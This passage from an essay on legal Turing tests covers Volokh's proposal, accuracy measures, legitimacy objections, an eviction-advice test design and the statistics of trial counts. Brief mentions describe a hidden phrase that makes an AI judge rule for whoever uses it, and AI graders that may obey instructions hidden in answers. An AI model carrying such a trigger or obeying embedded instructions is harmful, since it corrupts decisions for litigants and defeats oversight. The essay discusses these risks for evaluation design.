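He also considered the worry that persuasion can be manipulative, and quoted Cicero's warning that eloquence without wisdom does harm. He replied that retired judges have spent decades resisting trained persuaders and should be good at dismissing improper appeals to emotion. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) includes a comparison with baseball that suggests experience gives only partial protection. Umpires decide whether each pitch passes through the strike zone, and catchers can fool even professional umpires by receiving the ball with subtle movements that make a pitch outside the zone look like a strike. By one estimate Hasday cites, an expert at this can save a team up to 25 runs more than an average catcher over a season. Hasday likens it to a lawyer's skill at framing an argument so that a judge reaches the wrong decision.

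The comparison is imperfect because a retired judge, unlike an umpire who decides in an instant, can reread a brief and check its sources. However, a program that writes well is probably more likely to mislead with a calm, orderly argument that leaves something out than with emotional appeals. Experiments are needed to find out whether experienced readers catch such omissions.

Volokh partly conceded the point about correctness. Judges who develop new legal rules have to predict how people will respond to them, and a program might persuade the panel that its predictions are plausible only because the evaluators are poor at prediction. He still thought the test was the best measure available, "whether or not it's a great measure", because human judges have little foresight either.

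### Measuring accuracy directly

To decide what happened in a case, a judge has to work out which witnesses are lying or mistaken. Volokh proposed to test this skill by accuracy rather than persuasion. A program and several experienced judges would receive recordings of testimony, together with documents and summaries of forensic evidence. The organisers would know the truth of each case, perhaps because conclusive evidence came to light later, and would count how often each contestant found it. Volokh admitted that such cases are not fully representative, since many real disputes never have a sure answer.

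Hasday would apply direct measurement to whole decisions as well as facts. He counts Volokh among the commentators who think legal decisions are too indeterminate for anyone to show that an AI judge is more accurate than a human one. Hasday suggests three ways someone might show this.

The simplest evidence that a machine outperforms human experts is consensus. Everyone in professional baseball, including opponents of the technology, accepts that an automated system calls balls and strikes more accurately than umpires, who get about 8% of them wrong. Hasday acknowledges that no AI judge has that kind of acceptance in law. Even in baseball, people have to agree on what counts as a correct call. When a pitch barely clips the edge of the three-dimensional strike zone, umpires usually call it a ball, as players and fans expect, although the written rule arguably makes it a strike.

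Another way is to compare decisions by a chosen measure. The best-known example is bail, where a judge decides whether to release someone before trial. Supporters of algorithms say the purpose of bail decisions is to prevent flight and further crime while jailing as few people as possible. Hasday quotes an analysis by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by 14.4% to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by 18.5% to 41.9% without increasing crime. Critics reply that reducing racial disparities is an equally important purpose. If they are right, these figures measure only part of what a good bail decision should achieve. Hasday stresses that this kind of comparison is hard to apply to any area of law.

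He therefore proposes a measure that could cover more of the law. An AI judge would count as more accurate than a human judge if it better matched higher courts' decisions on appeal. This removes one weakness of Volokh's test if the appeal court decides without seeing the program's opinion, because good writing then cannot influence the standard. In the tenant's case, the program would have to predict that an appeal court would require her to pay, and a well-written opinion that predicted otherwise would be wrong. However, the standard still consists of human decisions, and appeal courts make mistakes. The measure also does not test the program's reasoning, since a program could predict the right winner for a bad reason.

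Hasday's remaining option relies on the way a program reaches its decisions. According to Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, if people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. For example, if three judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). Hasday argues that a program that reproduces the majority view of qualified judges could therefore be more accurate than a single judge. The theorem assumes that there is a right answer, which Volokh doubted for many legal questions. It also supports Hasday's argument less when judges share the same training and blind spots, because their errors are then not independent.

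### The syntax monster

Some critics think a court judge needs more than good output, so better measurement would not satisfy them. Volokh discussed an early version of this objection by Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, who argued that judging requires following rules, and an AI cannot truly follow them because it has not grown up among the people and customs that give them meaning. He replied by imagining two machines. Judge Hal applies programmed legal rules, while Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against binding precedents. Volokh thought that if the panel finds Robby's opinions more faithful to the rules than Hal's, it should not matter that only Hal follows rules internally.

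He gave a similar answer about sincerity. An AI judge should state reasons that support its decision, but they need not be the reasons that produced it. Human judges are often unsure why they believed a witness or used their discretion as they did, so they too offer explanations they hope will persuade.

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), the legal philosopher Afrouzi argued against this separation of a decision from its stated reasons. The "syntax monster" is an imaginary creature that predicts, word for word, what a human judge would write, from statistical patterns in existing texts alone. A Martian does the same by tracking every particle in the universe. Suppose the monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The true explanation is that certain patterns of characters appeared in certain documents. Tom wants to know what justifies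 the order, and this explanation offers no justification.

Afrouzi grants that the monster's written ruling would contain the same legal reasons as a human judge's, but those reasons were added afterwards and played no part in the decision. Afrouzi thinks any desirable legal system should require judges to decide on the basis of reasons that could justify the result, and the monster does not do this. The requirement matters most when the law is open and several results are defensible in advance. The chosen result is then right partly because a defensible process produced it, and Afrouzi does not think pattern matching is such a process.

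The argument depends on the premise that AI systems decide by correlation, however advanced they become, and not on their making mistakes or lacking consciousness or an understanding of language. This premise is also its weakest point. A system might write out arguments for both sides, find a flaw in one and change its answer, and the flaw may have played a part in the decision. Afrouzi holds that any such reasoning is still only prediction from correlations. But a human judge's reasoning depends on brain cells that do not themselves understand law, and Afrouzi does not hold that against human judges, on the grounds that conscious reasoning cannot be reduced to the activity of cells. Afrouzi largely assumes that a program's reasoning can be reduced to its statistics, which is the point in dispute.

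A blind test couldn't settle this disagreement, because Afrouzi already assumes that the rulings are indistinguishable. The objection also doesn't apply to much of Volokh's proposal. Afrouzi would let the monster replace an economist who forecasts markets or a critic who reviews novels, because nobody needs those texts to rest on a justifying reason. The same seems true of a brief, since the client wants it to persuade the court, and the court remains responsible for the decision.

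### Being heard by someone

*Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) separates questions of competence from questions of authority. Avery calls accuracy, bias and transparency "easy" problems because people can at least imagine solutions to them. The "hard" problem is whether law made by AI would be as legitimate as law made by people, even if the AI reproduced human legal reasoning perfectly. Avery treats this as an open question and collects arguments that the problem is real.

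One argument is that law consists partly of people giving reasons to one another. Avery imagines a woman who goes to a small-claims court to contest a fine. An AI system might apply the rules to her statement flawlessly, but a hearing also means that a person will listen to her and take responsibility for the answer. Another argument is that a judge must be able to hold reasons as their own and accept blame for acting on them, which requires a first-person point of view. Avery notes that legal positivists, who hold that a law can be valid whatever its moral merits, might reply that AI-written law is valid if the proper authorities adopt it by the proper procedure. Avery answers that this explains legal validity but doesn't show that people would regard such law as legitimate.

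Avery approached that question with an experiment that used three versions of a story about a court interpreting a statute on the use of a public park. The court works alone in one version and uses AI for research in another. In the third, AI does the research and writes the opinion, and the court merely approves it. The ruling's text is the same in all three, so differences in people's reactions must come from what they know about how the court produced it. One reason to take the hard problem seriously, according to Avery, is evidence that people see law as less authoritative when machines write it.

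A Modified John Henry Test hides the author's identity. That is fair when the question is who writes better, but the woman contesting her fine would know who had decided her case. Volokh accepted that public rejection of AI judges might be reason enough not to appoint them, even if the public's reasons were irrational. He expected attitudes to soften with familiarity, and pointed to American polls in which approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26% in 1969 to 60% in 1978. He also thought people might trust AI judges because they would have no friends among the lawyers and no elections to win. Those advantages could change how people feel about an AI judge, but they would not satisfy someone who believes that a person is owed a hearing by another person.

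### Choosing a court judge by test

Volokh acknowledged that putting AI judges in most American courts would require changing the federal and state constitutions. The software would also need strong protection from hacking, because one program might decide a large share of all cases and so be far more valuable to corrupt than a single human judge. He also worried about hidden faults, such as a particular phrase in a brief that makes the program rule for whoever uses it. Ten ordinary test cases would probably not contain the phrase, so a program could match the average judge in the test and still be easy to exploit in court.

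Other faults, such as bias, are easier to find in a program than in a person. Organisers can give a program the same case twice, changing only a witness's race or sex, and clear its memory in between, whereas a human judge would remember the first version. Volokh suggested repeating the main test about every three years as better programs appeared.

Politics would complicate the choice for the highest courts. A panel that reads statutes strictly by their wording may prefer a different program from a panel that gives more weight to their purpose. Volokh accepted this and suggested that elected politicians could serve as the evaluators. But a pass would then show that the program shares the panel's legal philosophy, as well as showing competence. He also allowed that people might reserve the most divisive constitutional questions for human judges, however good the program's opinions were.

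Such a test is therefore easier to justify for programs that draft rulings than for programs that decide cases. A human judge who examines a program's draft and adopts its reasons can answer for them, which meets much of what Afrouzi and Avery ask for. This safeguard works only if the judge examines the draft, and Afrouzi warns that overworked judges may approve it without doing so. A judge who decides each case afresh, however, saves little time by having the draft.

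Volokh suggested first trying AI judges in arbitration, where the parties to a contract agree to let a private decision-maker settle their disputes. A consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test cases and on the result, or range of results, that a fair arbitrator should reach in each. Comparing the program's decisions with these results would prevent it from passing on style alone. Parties who freely chose AI arbitration would also have agreed to do without a human hearing, although that is harder to say of consumers who accept an arbitration clause in the small print.

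## Who should ask the questions, answer them and judge the answers?

The same AI system can pass one version of a legal Turing test and fail another, because the result also depends on the people who take part. Organisers decide how skilled the human specialist should be, how long that person has to answer, what the questions cover and who assesses the answers. Most of these decisions favour one side, often in a way the organisers could predict.

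### Choosing the expert participants

Feigenbaum wanted the machine to compete against elite specialists and Volokh wanted average ones, and this choice alone can determine whether it passes. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an experiment that mixed eight language models' answers to Thai bar-exam questions with those of 42 students, without labelling them. The models averaged 13.12 points out of 30, slightly more than the students' 12.04. But the two best models scored 20, and the best student scored 21. Both averages were below the conventional pass mark of 15, so a system could have matched the average student and still failed the exam.

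A professional title does not guarantee skill at a particular task. In an experiment reported in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), lay people, law students, lawyers and language models tried to predict a hidden term in a contract. Across three contracts, the models were about twice as accurate as the people. But on the longest and most technical one, they beat the lawyers and only matched the lay people and students. Testing only lawyers would have made the models look stronger on that contract.

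The experts' working conditions also affect the result. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) put 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law to ChatGPT and to three lawyers, one for each field. The lawyers were unpaid, and one was a co-author of the study. They had to write short summaries, which lawyers rarely give clients, and often took days or weeks to reply. Lay readers preferred ChatGPT's advice, but low pay and an unfamiliar format both favour the machine, so this is weak evidence about how its advice compares with that of a lawyer working for a fee. Organisers can avoid this bias by paying the usual rate and allowing as much time as the job normally takes.

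Expert participants also need their usual research tools, since clients would not want a lawyer to advise from memory. Whether to allow AI is harder to decide. If organisers ban it, they compare the system with lawyers working without AI, which may not be how lawyers in that field now work. If they allow it, the two sets of answers will probably be more alike, and a tie may mean only that both came largely from language models. An unenforced ban is worse than either, because nobody will know which comparison took place. Organisers who can afford it could recruit one group without AI and another with its usual AI tools, and report the results separately.

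### Asking the questions

In Turing's game, the inquirer also gives the verdict. This makes an identification test harder for a machine, because an inquirer who becomes suspicious can use the next question to test that suspicion. Zhang and colleagues compared inquirers who gave the verdict with judges who only read finished conversations, in a study of six tasks that *Nature Human Behaviour* published on 26 October 2026. Their preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, reports that the readers recognised 66% of the human speakers and 47% of the machines. In a live version, inquirers questioned a person and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and identified the machine every time.

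Besides questioning it live, inquirers could sometimes identify GPT-3.5 Turbo from its refusals to answer or its response times. When the researchers then tried a Llama model with its safeguards disabled, inquirers began to make mistakes, although they did better in longer conversations. Readers of finished conversations gained little from extra length, so choosing the next question seems to help more than having more text to read. Both models are old, and a current system would probably be harder to identify.

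If the same person asks the questions and judges the answers in a preference test, they may ask the two players different follow-up questions, so that the answers are no longer comparable, or set traps for the suspected machine. Volokh's panel avoids this by reading finished work, but that favours a system that handles follow-up questions badly. A reasonable compromise is for one lawyer to ask every player the same opening question and the same follow-up, which changes an important fact, and for other lawyers to judge the transcripts.

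The kind of question matters as much as who asks it. Lawyers and AI systems tend to look equal on routine questions, because competent ones of either kind will get most of them right. Harder questions can reveal a weakness that isn't visible in the total score. One question in the Thai exam required distinguishing the rules for how business partners manage a firm among themselves from the rules for their liability to outsiders. Three of the eight models scored zero or one on it, even though the models did slightly better than the students overall.

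Unsettled questions test argument, but they also give evaluators more room to reward the conclusion they prefer. German examination law has a useful rule for this, which Nagl (2026) explains in *SoK*, a review of how people and machines grade legal writing. Examiners may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, but they may give it fewer points if the argument is weak.

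Someone who checks a question before answering it has an advantage when the question contains a false premise. In one of the traffic cases used by Schneiders and colleagues, a man's father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT treated this name as correct and answered that the section prohibits unnecessary obstruction. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which makes it an offence to break a traffic order for a particular road. Clients often get the name of a law wrong, so a test made up only of well-formed questions would leave out an important part of a lawyer's job.

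### Instructions, length and format

Telling an AI system to imitate a person helps it in an identification test, as a persona helped GPT-4.5 in the experiment UC San Diego described. But imitating a person is not part of a lawyer's job and can make the answers worse.

In *A moral Turing test*, which has a Google DeepMind co-author, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected written justifications for choices in moral and everyday dilemmas from people and GPT-3.5 models. Other participants guessed who had written each one and said whether they agreed with it. In the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, they tended to agree more with the models. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 rewrite one model's answers to make them shorter and add typing errors. People became worse at identifying the machine,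 but they no longer preferred its answers in the difficult dilemmas. A system instructed to seem human could therefore do better in an identification test and worse in a preference test.

Nagl cites evidence that longer written answers and those with more legal jargon get higher grades, which favours whichever side writes more. ChatGPT did not have this advantage in the study by Schneiders and colleagues, where its answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170. However, its answers scored as harder to read, and the researchers suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. The researchers chose not to match the answers for length or complexity because they thought artificial limits would distort the advice.

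Editing the answers afterwards carries a similar risk. Schneiders's team removed restatements of the facts from some of the lawyers' advice and had legal experts confirm that the meaning had not changed. It is safer to give both sides the same word range and headings before they start. The range should match the length of a real letter of advice, because a very tight limit favours a system that can summarise instantly over a lawyer who is used to explaining exceptions.

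### Lay, expert and AI evaluators

Lay people are the easiest evaluators to recruit, and their reactions matter because many users of legal AI will have no lawyer. Schneiders and colleagues asked lay participants to rate, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice. Among 50 people who did not know the source, ChatGPT's advice averaged 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. ChatGPT's advice also scored higher when the researchers repeated the experiment with 78 others, averaging 7.08 to the lawyers' 6.82.

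In a separate experiment, 110 lay readers rated how likely each text was to have come from a lawyer. They could tell lawyers' texts from ChatGPT's, but only weakly. The probability that a participant had correctly ranked a random pair, one text from each source, was 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Nobody checked whether the advice was accurate, and the readers could hardly have done so. In one case, a council had told a homeowner to put up a basic timber fence instead of a metal one. ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height rules needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, except in places such as conservation areas. To choose between these answers, a lay reader would have to look up planning law. Lay evaluators can say whether advice is clear and whether they would follow it, but their answers do not show whether the advice is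 legally sound.

Expert evaluators can check the law, but they often disagree. Nagl describes a German study in which 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 mock-exam scripts. They had a model solution but no points scheme, and the highest and lowest grades for a script were on average 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale. In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors marked the same essays. The reliability of one professor's grade, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.58, but the average of all 17 reached 0.96. A standard formula estimates the reliability of a panel of *k* evaluators from the reliability *r* of one:

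panel reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.58, the average rating from a panel of three has a reliability of about 0.81, and from a panel of five about 0.87. Most of the benefit comes from the first few extra evaluators. Adding evaluators does not correct a bias that they all share, such as a liking for jargon.

A marking scheme written for the particular question also improves agreement, according to Nagl. For ranking answers, comparing them in pairs may work better still. When attorneys assessed answers written at three levels of quality, paired comparisons recovered the intended order better than scoring against a scheme did. This supports preference tests, although a ranking does not show whether the better answer is good enough to send to a client.

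AI evaluators are cheap and can be good at telling humans from machines. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, on labelled human and machine answers, and compared the classifiers with people on several tasks. They also gave ChatGPT one labelled conversation as an example, then asked it to identify the speakers in others.

| Task and evaluator | Human answers recognised | Machine answers recognised |
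|---|---|---|
| Image captions: people | 67% | 46% |
| Image captions: trained classifier | 72% | 83% |
| Conversations: people | 66% | 47% |
| Conversations: trained classifier | 65% | 67% |
| Conversations: ChatGPT with one example | 59% | 56% |

The classifier achieved its conversation score from single sentences, whereas people read whole conversations, but it had trained on far more labelled examples. When the researchers limited the classifiers to as many labelled examples as a group of human evaluators had received, people did better on captions and about equally well on conversations. The classifiers also did worse on models they had not trained on. They apparently relied on different clues from people, since Blenderbot, the chatbot that people found hardest to detect in conversation, was the easiest for the classifier.

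Grading legal answers is a different task, and the evidence that AI can do it well is encouraging but incomplete. *BenGER* (2026) compares GPT-5.4-mini's grades for German legal answers with the average grades of blind human reviewers. The correlation was 0.76, and the grades differed by an average of 2.7 grade points. The reviewers also disagreed widely with one another. On answers written by people, GPT-5.4-mini met a formal standard for replacing a randomly chosen reviewer. A Turing test also needs fair grades for machine-written answers. Nagl warns that AI evaluators tend to favour long answers, vary between runs and may obey instructions hidden in the answers. They are more useful for checking a panel's work than for replacing the panel.

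### When evaluators guess the source

A preference test is blind only if evaluators cannot work out who wrote the answers, so removing the names is not enough. Schneiders's team had to delete openings such as "As a lawyer" from three of ChatGPT's answers when preparing their identification experiment. In the study by Garcia and colleagues, people identified the source correctly 64% of the time with one model and 71% with a newer one. Length, typing errors and the use of "I" influenced their guesses.

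The label alone can change what lawyers think of a document. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, showed 75 Czech lawyers and law students two acknowledgements of debt, one brief and one more detailed. People had written both, and both met the legal requirements. One group saw the brief document labelled as AI-generated and the detailed one as human-written, and the other saw the labels reversed. The documents averaged 4.69 out of 5 for correctness when labelled as human work and 4.21 when labelled as AI work. Thirty-five participants rated the "human" document as more correct, seven rated the "AI" document as more correct, and 33 rated them equally.

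Participants also preferred the detailed document overall, but the labels could cancel this preference. When the detailed document had the AI label, it scored 4.44 for correctness and the brief one scored 4.50. When it had the human label, it scored 4.87 and the brief one scored 4.00, and nobody rated the brief one as more correct. Lawyers seemed less affected by the labels than students, but the difference was not statistically significant.

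Evaluators in a blind test see no labels, but they may still guess who wrote each answer. Garcia and colleagues found that people agreed less with justifications they believed to be AI-written, regardless of who wrote them. The belief may have caused the disagreement, or people may have attributed answers they disliked to a machine. Harasta's experiment is stronger evidence of causation because the researchers assigned the labels. Together, the two studies make it likely that a lawyer who suspects a machine wrote an answer will mark it down.

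A hypothetical calculation shows how this distorts a preference test. Suppose the AI system's answers are exactly as good as the lawyers', so that unbiased evaluators would prefer each half the time. Every evaluator privately guesses which answer is the machine's, and 60% of the time chooses the one that they think is human. If *c* is the share of guesses that are correct, the system's win rate is:

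win rate = 0.4*c* + 0.6(1 − *c*)

When the guesses are no better than chance, *c* is 0.5 and the win rate is 50%, because the prejudice affects both sides equally. If 70% of the guesses are correct, the win rate falls to 46%, and at 90% it falls to 42%, although the answers are no worse. Evaluators who prefer AI would distort the result in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues found that 33 AI experts recognised machine-written text better than other people did. Such evaluators would be useful in an identification test but would make a preference test harder to keep blind.

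Knowing the source does not always lower the machine's score. In the first experiment by Schneiders and colleagues, another 50 lay readers were told who had written each piece of advice. They rated ChatGPT's advice 7.42 and the lawyers' 7.30, a difference that was not significant. ChatGPT's lead disappeared mainly because the lawyers' ratings were higher than in the blind group. Organisers therefore can't correct for prejudice just by adding a few points to the machine's score.

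Asking judges which answer they prefer before mentioning AI helps keep their suspicions about AI from affecting their choice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, American adults compared ten pairs of moral judgements, assuming that people had written all of them. They learned only afterwards that a computer had written some of the passages, and then tried to identify which ones. Their guesses therefore could not influence their ratings, but lawyers who take part in such a study now may suspect AI from the start.

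The guesses evaluators make about the source after judging the answers are an imperfect check on the blinding, because an evaluator who admired an answer may be reluctant to attribute it to a machine. A separate group that only guesses the source gives a better measure of how recognisable the answers are.

### A design for eviction cases

Suppose a legal-aid organisation wants to know whether an AI system can give tenants their first written advice on defending an eviction case. It limits the test to homes in one state and to landlords suing over unpaid rent or a broken lease term. Notice periods and defences vary from place to place, so everyone involved should work with the same law. The organisation tests the claim that the system advises at least as well as a lawyer who regularly defends tenants in that state.

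**Inquirers.** Two lawyers from a tenants' advice service write the questions from closed files, after changing identifying details. They know what tenants ask and tend to leave out. A landlord's lawyer reviews the set to make sure it includes cases that tenants cannot win. One of the inquirers then plays the tenant, and each participant may ask up to three questions before advising. The inquirer replies from a fact sheet so that the facts are the same for everyone. After receiving the advice, the inquirer sends a prepared follow-up that changes one fact. A clerk relays all messages at fixed intervals so that a fast reply does not reveal the machine. The inquirers do not evaluate the answers, because they know where the difficulties are and may have guessed which participant is the machine.

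**Expert participants.** The organisers choose lawyers at random from those in the state who have defended at least twenty eviction cases in the past two years, since the system would replace their work. The lawyers receive their usual hourly rate and have two hours for each case. They can use a legal database but not AI, and they work in a supervised room to enforce this. A second group works under the same conditions but with its usual AI tools, to show whether the system also matches lawyers who use AI. A few new lawyers with no housing experience also take part. If the evaluators do not rate them below the specialists, the test is probably too easy or the evaluators too inconsistent.

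**Evaluators.** Five people who do not work with the participants assess each case. They include tenants' lawyers, landlords' lawyers and retired housing judges, because lawyers who always act for one side may share a view of which defences are serious. Averaging five assessments should give a fairly reliable result. Before reading any answers, each evaluator researches the case and notes the defences they would raise, as MYCIN's evaluators wrote down their own prescriptions. This makes them less likely to accept a polished answer that misses a recent ruling. A separate group of tenants judges whether each answer makes clear what to do next, which they can do without knowing the law.

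The organisers include questions on several kinds of case and report the results for each kind, so that success on routine cases does not hide failure on others.

| Type | Share | Example | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 40% | The landlord gave too few days' notice | This is much of the daily work |
| Missing fact | 20% | The tenant doesn't mention that the landlord accepted part of the rent | A good adviser asks before answering |
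| Unsettled | 20% | The landlord allowed a dog in conversation, but the lease forbids pets | There is no settled answer, so argument matters |
| False premise | 10% | The tenant wants to use a defence that the state has abolished | Good advice corrects the mistake |
| No good defence | 10% | The rent is unpaid and the notice is valid | Tenants need honest bad news in time to negotiate or move |

The dog example comes from a property question used by Schneiders and colleagues. ChatGPT said the landlord's spoken consent might change the contract if the tenant could prove it, and suggested contacting a housing charity. The lawyer considered whether anyone can change a lease orally, and warned that a clause requiring written changes would be binding. A tenant would benefit from both points. In this test, a participant could also ask whether the lease contains such a clause.

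The lawyers and the system receive the same instructions. They must write to the tenant in 400 to 600 words, under fixed headings for the defences, the legal authorities, the evidence to collect and the next deadline. They must state what is uncertain, and leave out greetings and anything about themselves. Nobody tells the system to sound human, because that might lead it to add mistakes or leave out useful detail. The clerk corrects spelling and standardises the layout but changes nothing else. In a pilot, the organisers run a trained classifier on the answers to look for remaining signs of whether a lawyer or the system wrote them, and they adjust the instructions if it finds any that people might notice.

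The evaluators say which of two answers they would rather a tenant received, and then whether each is safe to send unchanged, since the better answer may still be dangerous. They must not mark a defensible argument wrong just because they would have argued differently. They learn that AI took part only after submitting all their ratings, and then guess the source of each answer and say how confident they are. A separate panel of housing lawyers only guesses the sources. If that panel can reliably pick out the system's answers, the organisers should not treat the win rate as a measure of quality alone, and should revise the format and repeat the test with new evaluators.

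## What counts as a pass, and how many trials does it take?

The organisers of an experiment like the eviction test need a rule for turning the evaluators' judgements into a verdict. Researchers and critics have used or proposed several rules, and the same results can pass under one and fail under another. A trial here is one judgement by one evaluator, and the organisers also need enough trials for the verdict to mean anything.

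### Four pass marks

The lowest pass mark, fooling people in 30% of games, comes from a prediction by Turing that others have since treated as a goal. It is not demanding, since even ELIZA reached 23%.

A machine can meet this standard even if people can tell it from a human. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) reports that 28 of 41 participants (68%) correctly identified a language model that had no special instructions to seem human, so the model narrowly met Turing's forecast. But if all 41 had been guessing, 28 or more would have been right only about 1.4% of the time, so the participants were almost certainly detecting some difference. In a stricter format, 27 of 29 participants were right.

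Turing's own question was harder. He asked whether the inquirer would be wrong as often with the machine as with the man it replaced. To answer that, organisers have to run a second set of games with only human players and use the error rate in those games as the pass mark.

Under a common modern rule, the machine passes if evaluators do no better than chance, which is 50% when they choose between two players. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that this makes the test statistical, so it needs repeated conversations. A quirk of the speaker unrelated to intelligence can decide the result of a single open-ended conversation, and even if both players were human, the evaluator would still have to name one of them as the machine.

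The 50% benchmark is harder to interpret when evaluators see one piece of work at a time. In *BEAGLE*, Wang, Cohn and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that imitates students learning to program. They showed 71 people recordings of code being written and asked whether a student or an AI system had produced each one. Participants attributed 56.6% of the simulated recordings to students, which is above 50%, but they attributed 62.2% of the real recordings to students, so the simulated ones did slightly worse.

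Feigenbaum also used chance as the benchmark, but his machine needs to meet it in only one field out of three.

Preference tests use the win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which evaluators prefer the system's answer. A win rate of 50% means the system matches the lawyers it faced, and anything higher means it beats them. Requiring at least 50% is close to Volokh's standard of doing at least as well as the average practitioner. But the win rate doesn't measure the margin in each comparison, so a system could narrowly win 70% of its comparisons and give dangerous advice in the other 30%.

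### Why 33 right out of 60 settles little

Suppose the evaluators in a legal test identify the machine in 33 of 60 trials, or 55%. Guessing would produce a result at least that far from half about 52% of the time, so the organisers can't say that the evaluators beat chance. They also can't conclude from this result that lawyers are unable to tell the system from a colleague.

A confidence interval shows why they should not. The evaluators have some true rate of success, the one they would reach over an unlimited number of similar trials, and 60 trials give only a rough estimate of it. A 95% confidence interval is a range worked out by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. One good method for percentages is the Wilson interval. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, used it when sixteen professors of contract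 law compared their colleagues' answers with those of two AI systems. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of trials and *z* is 1.96, then:

interval = (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 33 out of 60, this gives a range from about 42% to 67%, so the evaluators could be guessing or could be spotting the machine two-thirds of the time.

The test was also unlikely to catch a machine that gives itself away only some of the time. With 60 trials, evaluators need 39 correct answers to beat chance at the usual 5% level. If their true rate is 60%, they will reach 39 only about a quarter of the time, so the machine will "pass" in roughly three experiments out of four. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real difference the power of a test, and they usually aim for 80%. The number of trials needed to tell a true rate of 60% from 50% with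 that power is about:

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / 0.1² ≈ 194

The 1.96 sets the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the 80% power. It therefore takes many more than 60 trials for a failure to beat chance to be even moderately informative.

### Showing that a difference is small

Organisers can show that evaluators' true rate is close enough to 50% for the difference not to matter, usually with an equivalence test. No experiment can show that it is exactly 50%. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends these tests to psychologists, who often conclude that an effect is absent merely because a test did not detect one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, criticise the same inference in the life sciences.

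The organisers first fix a margin, say 10 percentage points either side of 50%. They then test two claims, that the true rate is 60% or more and that it is 40% or less. If the data rule out both, each at the 5% level, the organisers can conclude that the true rate lies between 40% and 60%. Tomek and colleagues explain that this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin. For 33 out of 60, the 90% interval runs from about 44% to 65%. It includes 50% but extends above 60%, so the organisers have shown neither a difference from chance nor equivalence to it.

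The lower limit matters because evaluators can be wrong more often than chance, as Jones and Bergen's inquirers were about GPT-4.5 with a persona. Those inquirers could tell the players apart, but they usually took the machine for the human. A machine that seems more human than people do passes in the popular sense, but it is not equivalent to them.

If the true rate is exactly 50%, showing equivalence within 10 points with 80% power takes about 214 trials, slightly more than detecting a 10-point difference. That is the most favourable assumption available. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives an example from comparisons of two machine-learning methods, where 12 runs of each are enough if the methods perform identically. If the true difference is a little over half the margin, the power of the same design drops from about 80%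 to 36%, and researchers need about 42 runs. Turing tests behave the same way:

| What the organisers want to show | Evaluators' true rate | Independent trials for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators beat chance | 60% | 194 |
| Evaluators are within 10 points of chance | 50% | 214 |
| Evaluators are within 10 points of chance | 53% | 314 |
| Evaluators are within 10 points of chance | 55% | 612 |
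| Evaluators are within 5 points of chance | 50% | 856 |

A preference test can require fewer trials, because a system that does better than the lawyers also passes. The organisers only need to rule out a win rate of 40% or less. If the system is exactly as good as the lawyers, about 155 trials are enough.

Choosing a margin requires a judgement about consequences. By convention, drug regulators treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio between them lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Turing tests have no comparable standard, so organisers should announce a margin in advance and defend it. Tomek and colleagues suggest identifying the smallest result that would change practice. A legal-aid organisation might decide not to send tenants to a system whose advice lost to a lawyer's more than 55% of the time, which would give it a margin of five percentage points.

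Another option is to report the tightest margin that the data support and let readers decide whether it is tight enough. For 33 out of 60, that margin is 15 or 16 points, depending on the formula. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, takes this approach because its researchers did not want the result to depend on a threshold they had picked. The study also illustrates the problem of having very many trials. With its more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter can be distinguished from chance. In a Turing test with 11,000 trials, evaluators who are right 51% of the time would beat chance at the 5% level, but the difference would be too small for a client to care about.

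### When 320 trials are worth 164

All of these figures assume independent trials, but in practice each evaluator usually judges many answers. One lawyer may recognize chatbots' habits and be right nearly every time, while another may rely on a misleading cue. In the *BEAGLE* experiment, a participant who said that real students follow clear patterns of thought, while AI samples appear in no particular order, was right only 33% of the time. Asking that person to judge another twelve recordings would mostly have measured the same mistaken theory again.

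Statisticians allow for this with the design effect. If each evaluator does *m* trials and *ρ* is the correlation between two trials by the same evaluator, then:

effective number of trials = total trials / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose 16 evaluators do 20 trials each, and the correlation between trials by the same evaluator is only 0.05. Dividing the 320 trials by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 gives the equivalent of about 164 independent trials. That is too few to detect a 10-point difference or to show equivalence within 10 points, although the organisers thought they had enough for either.

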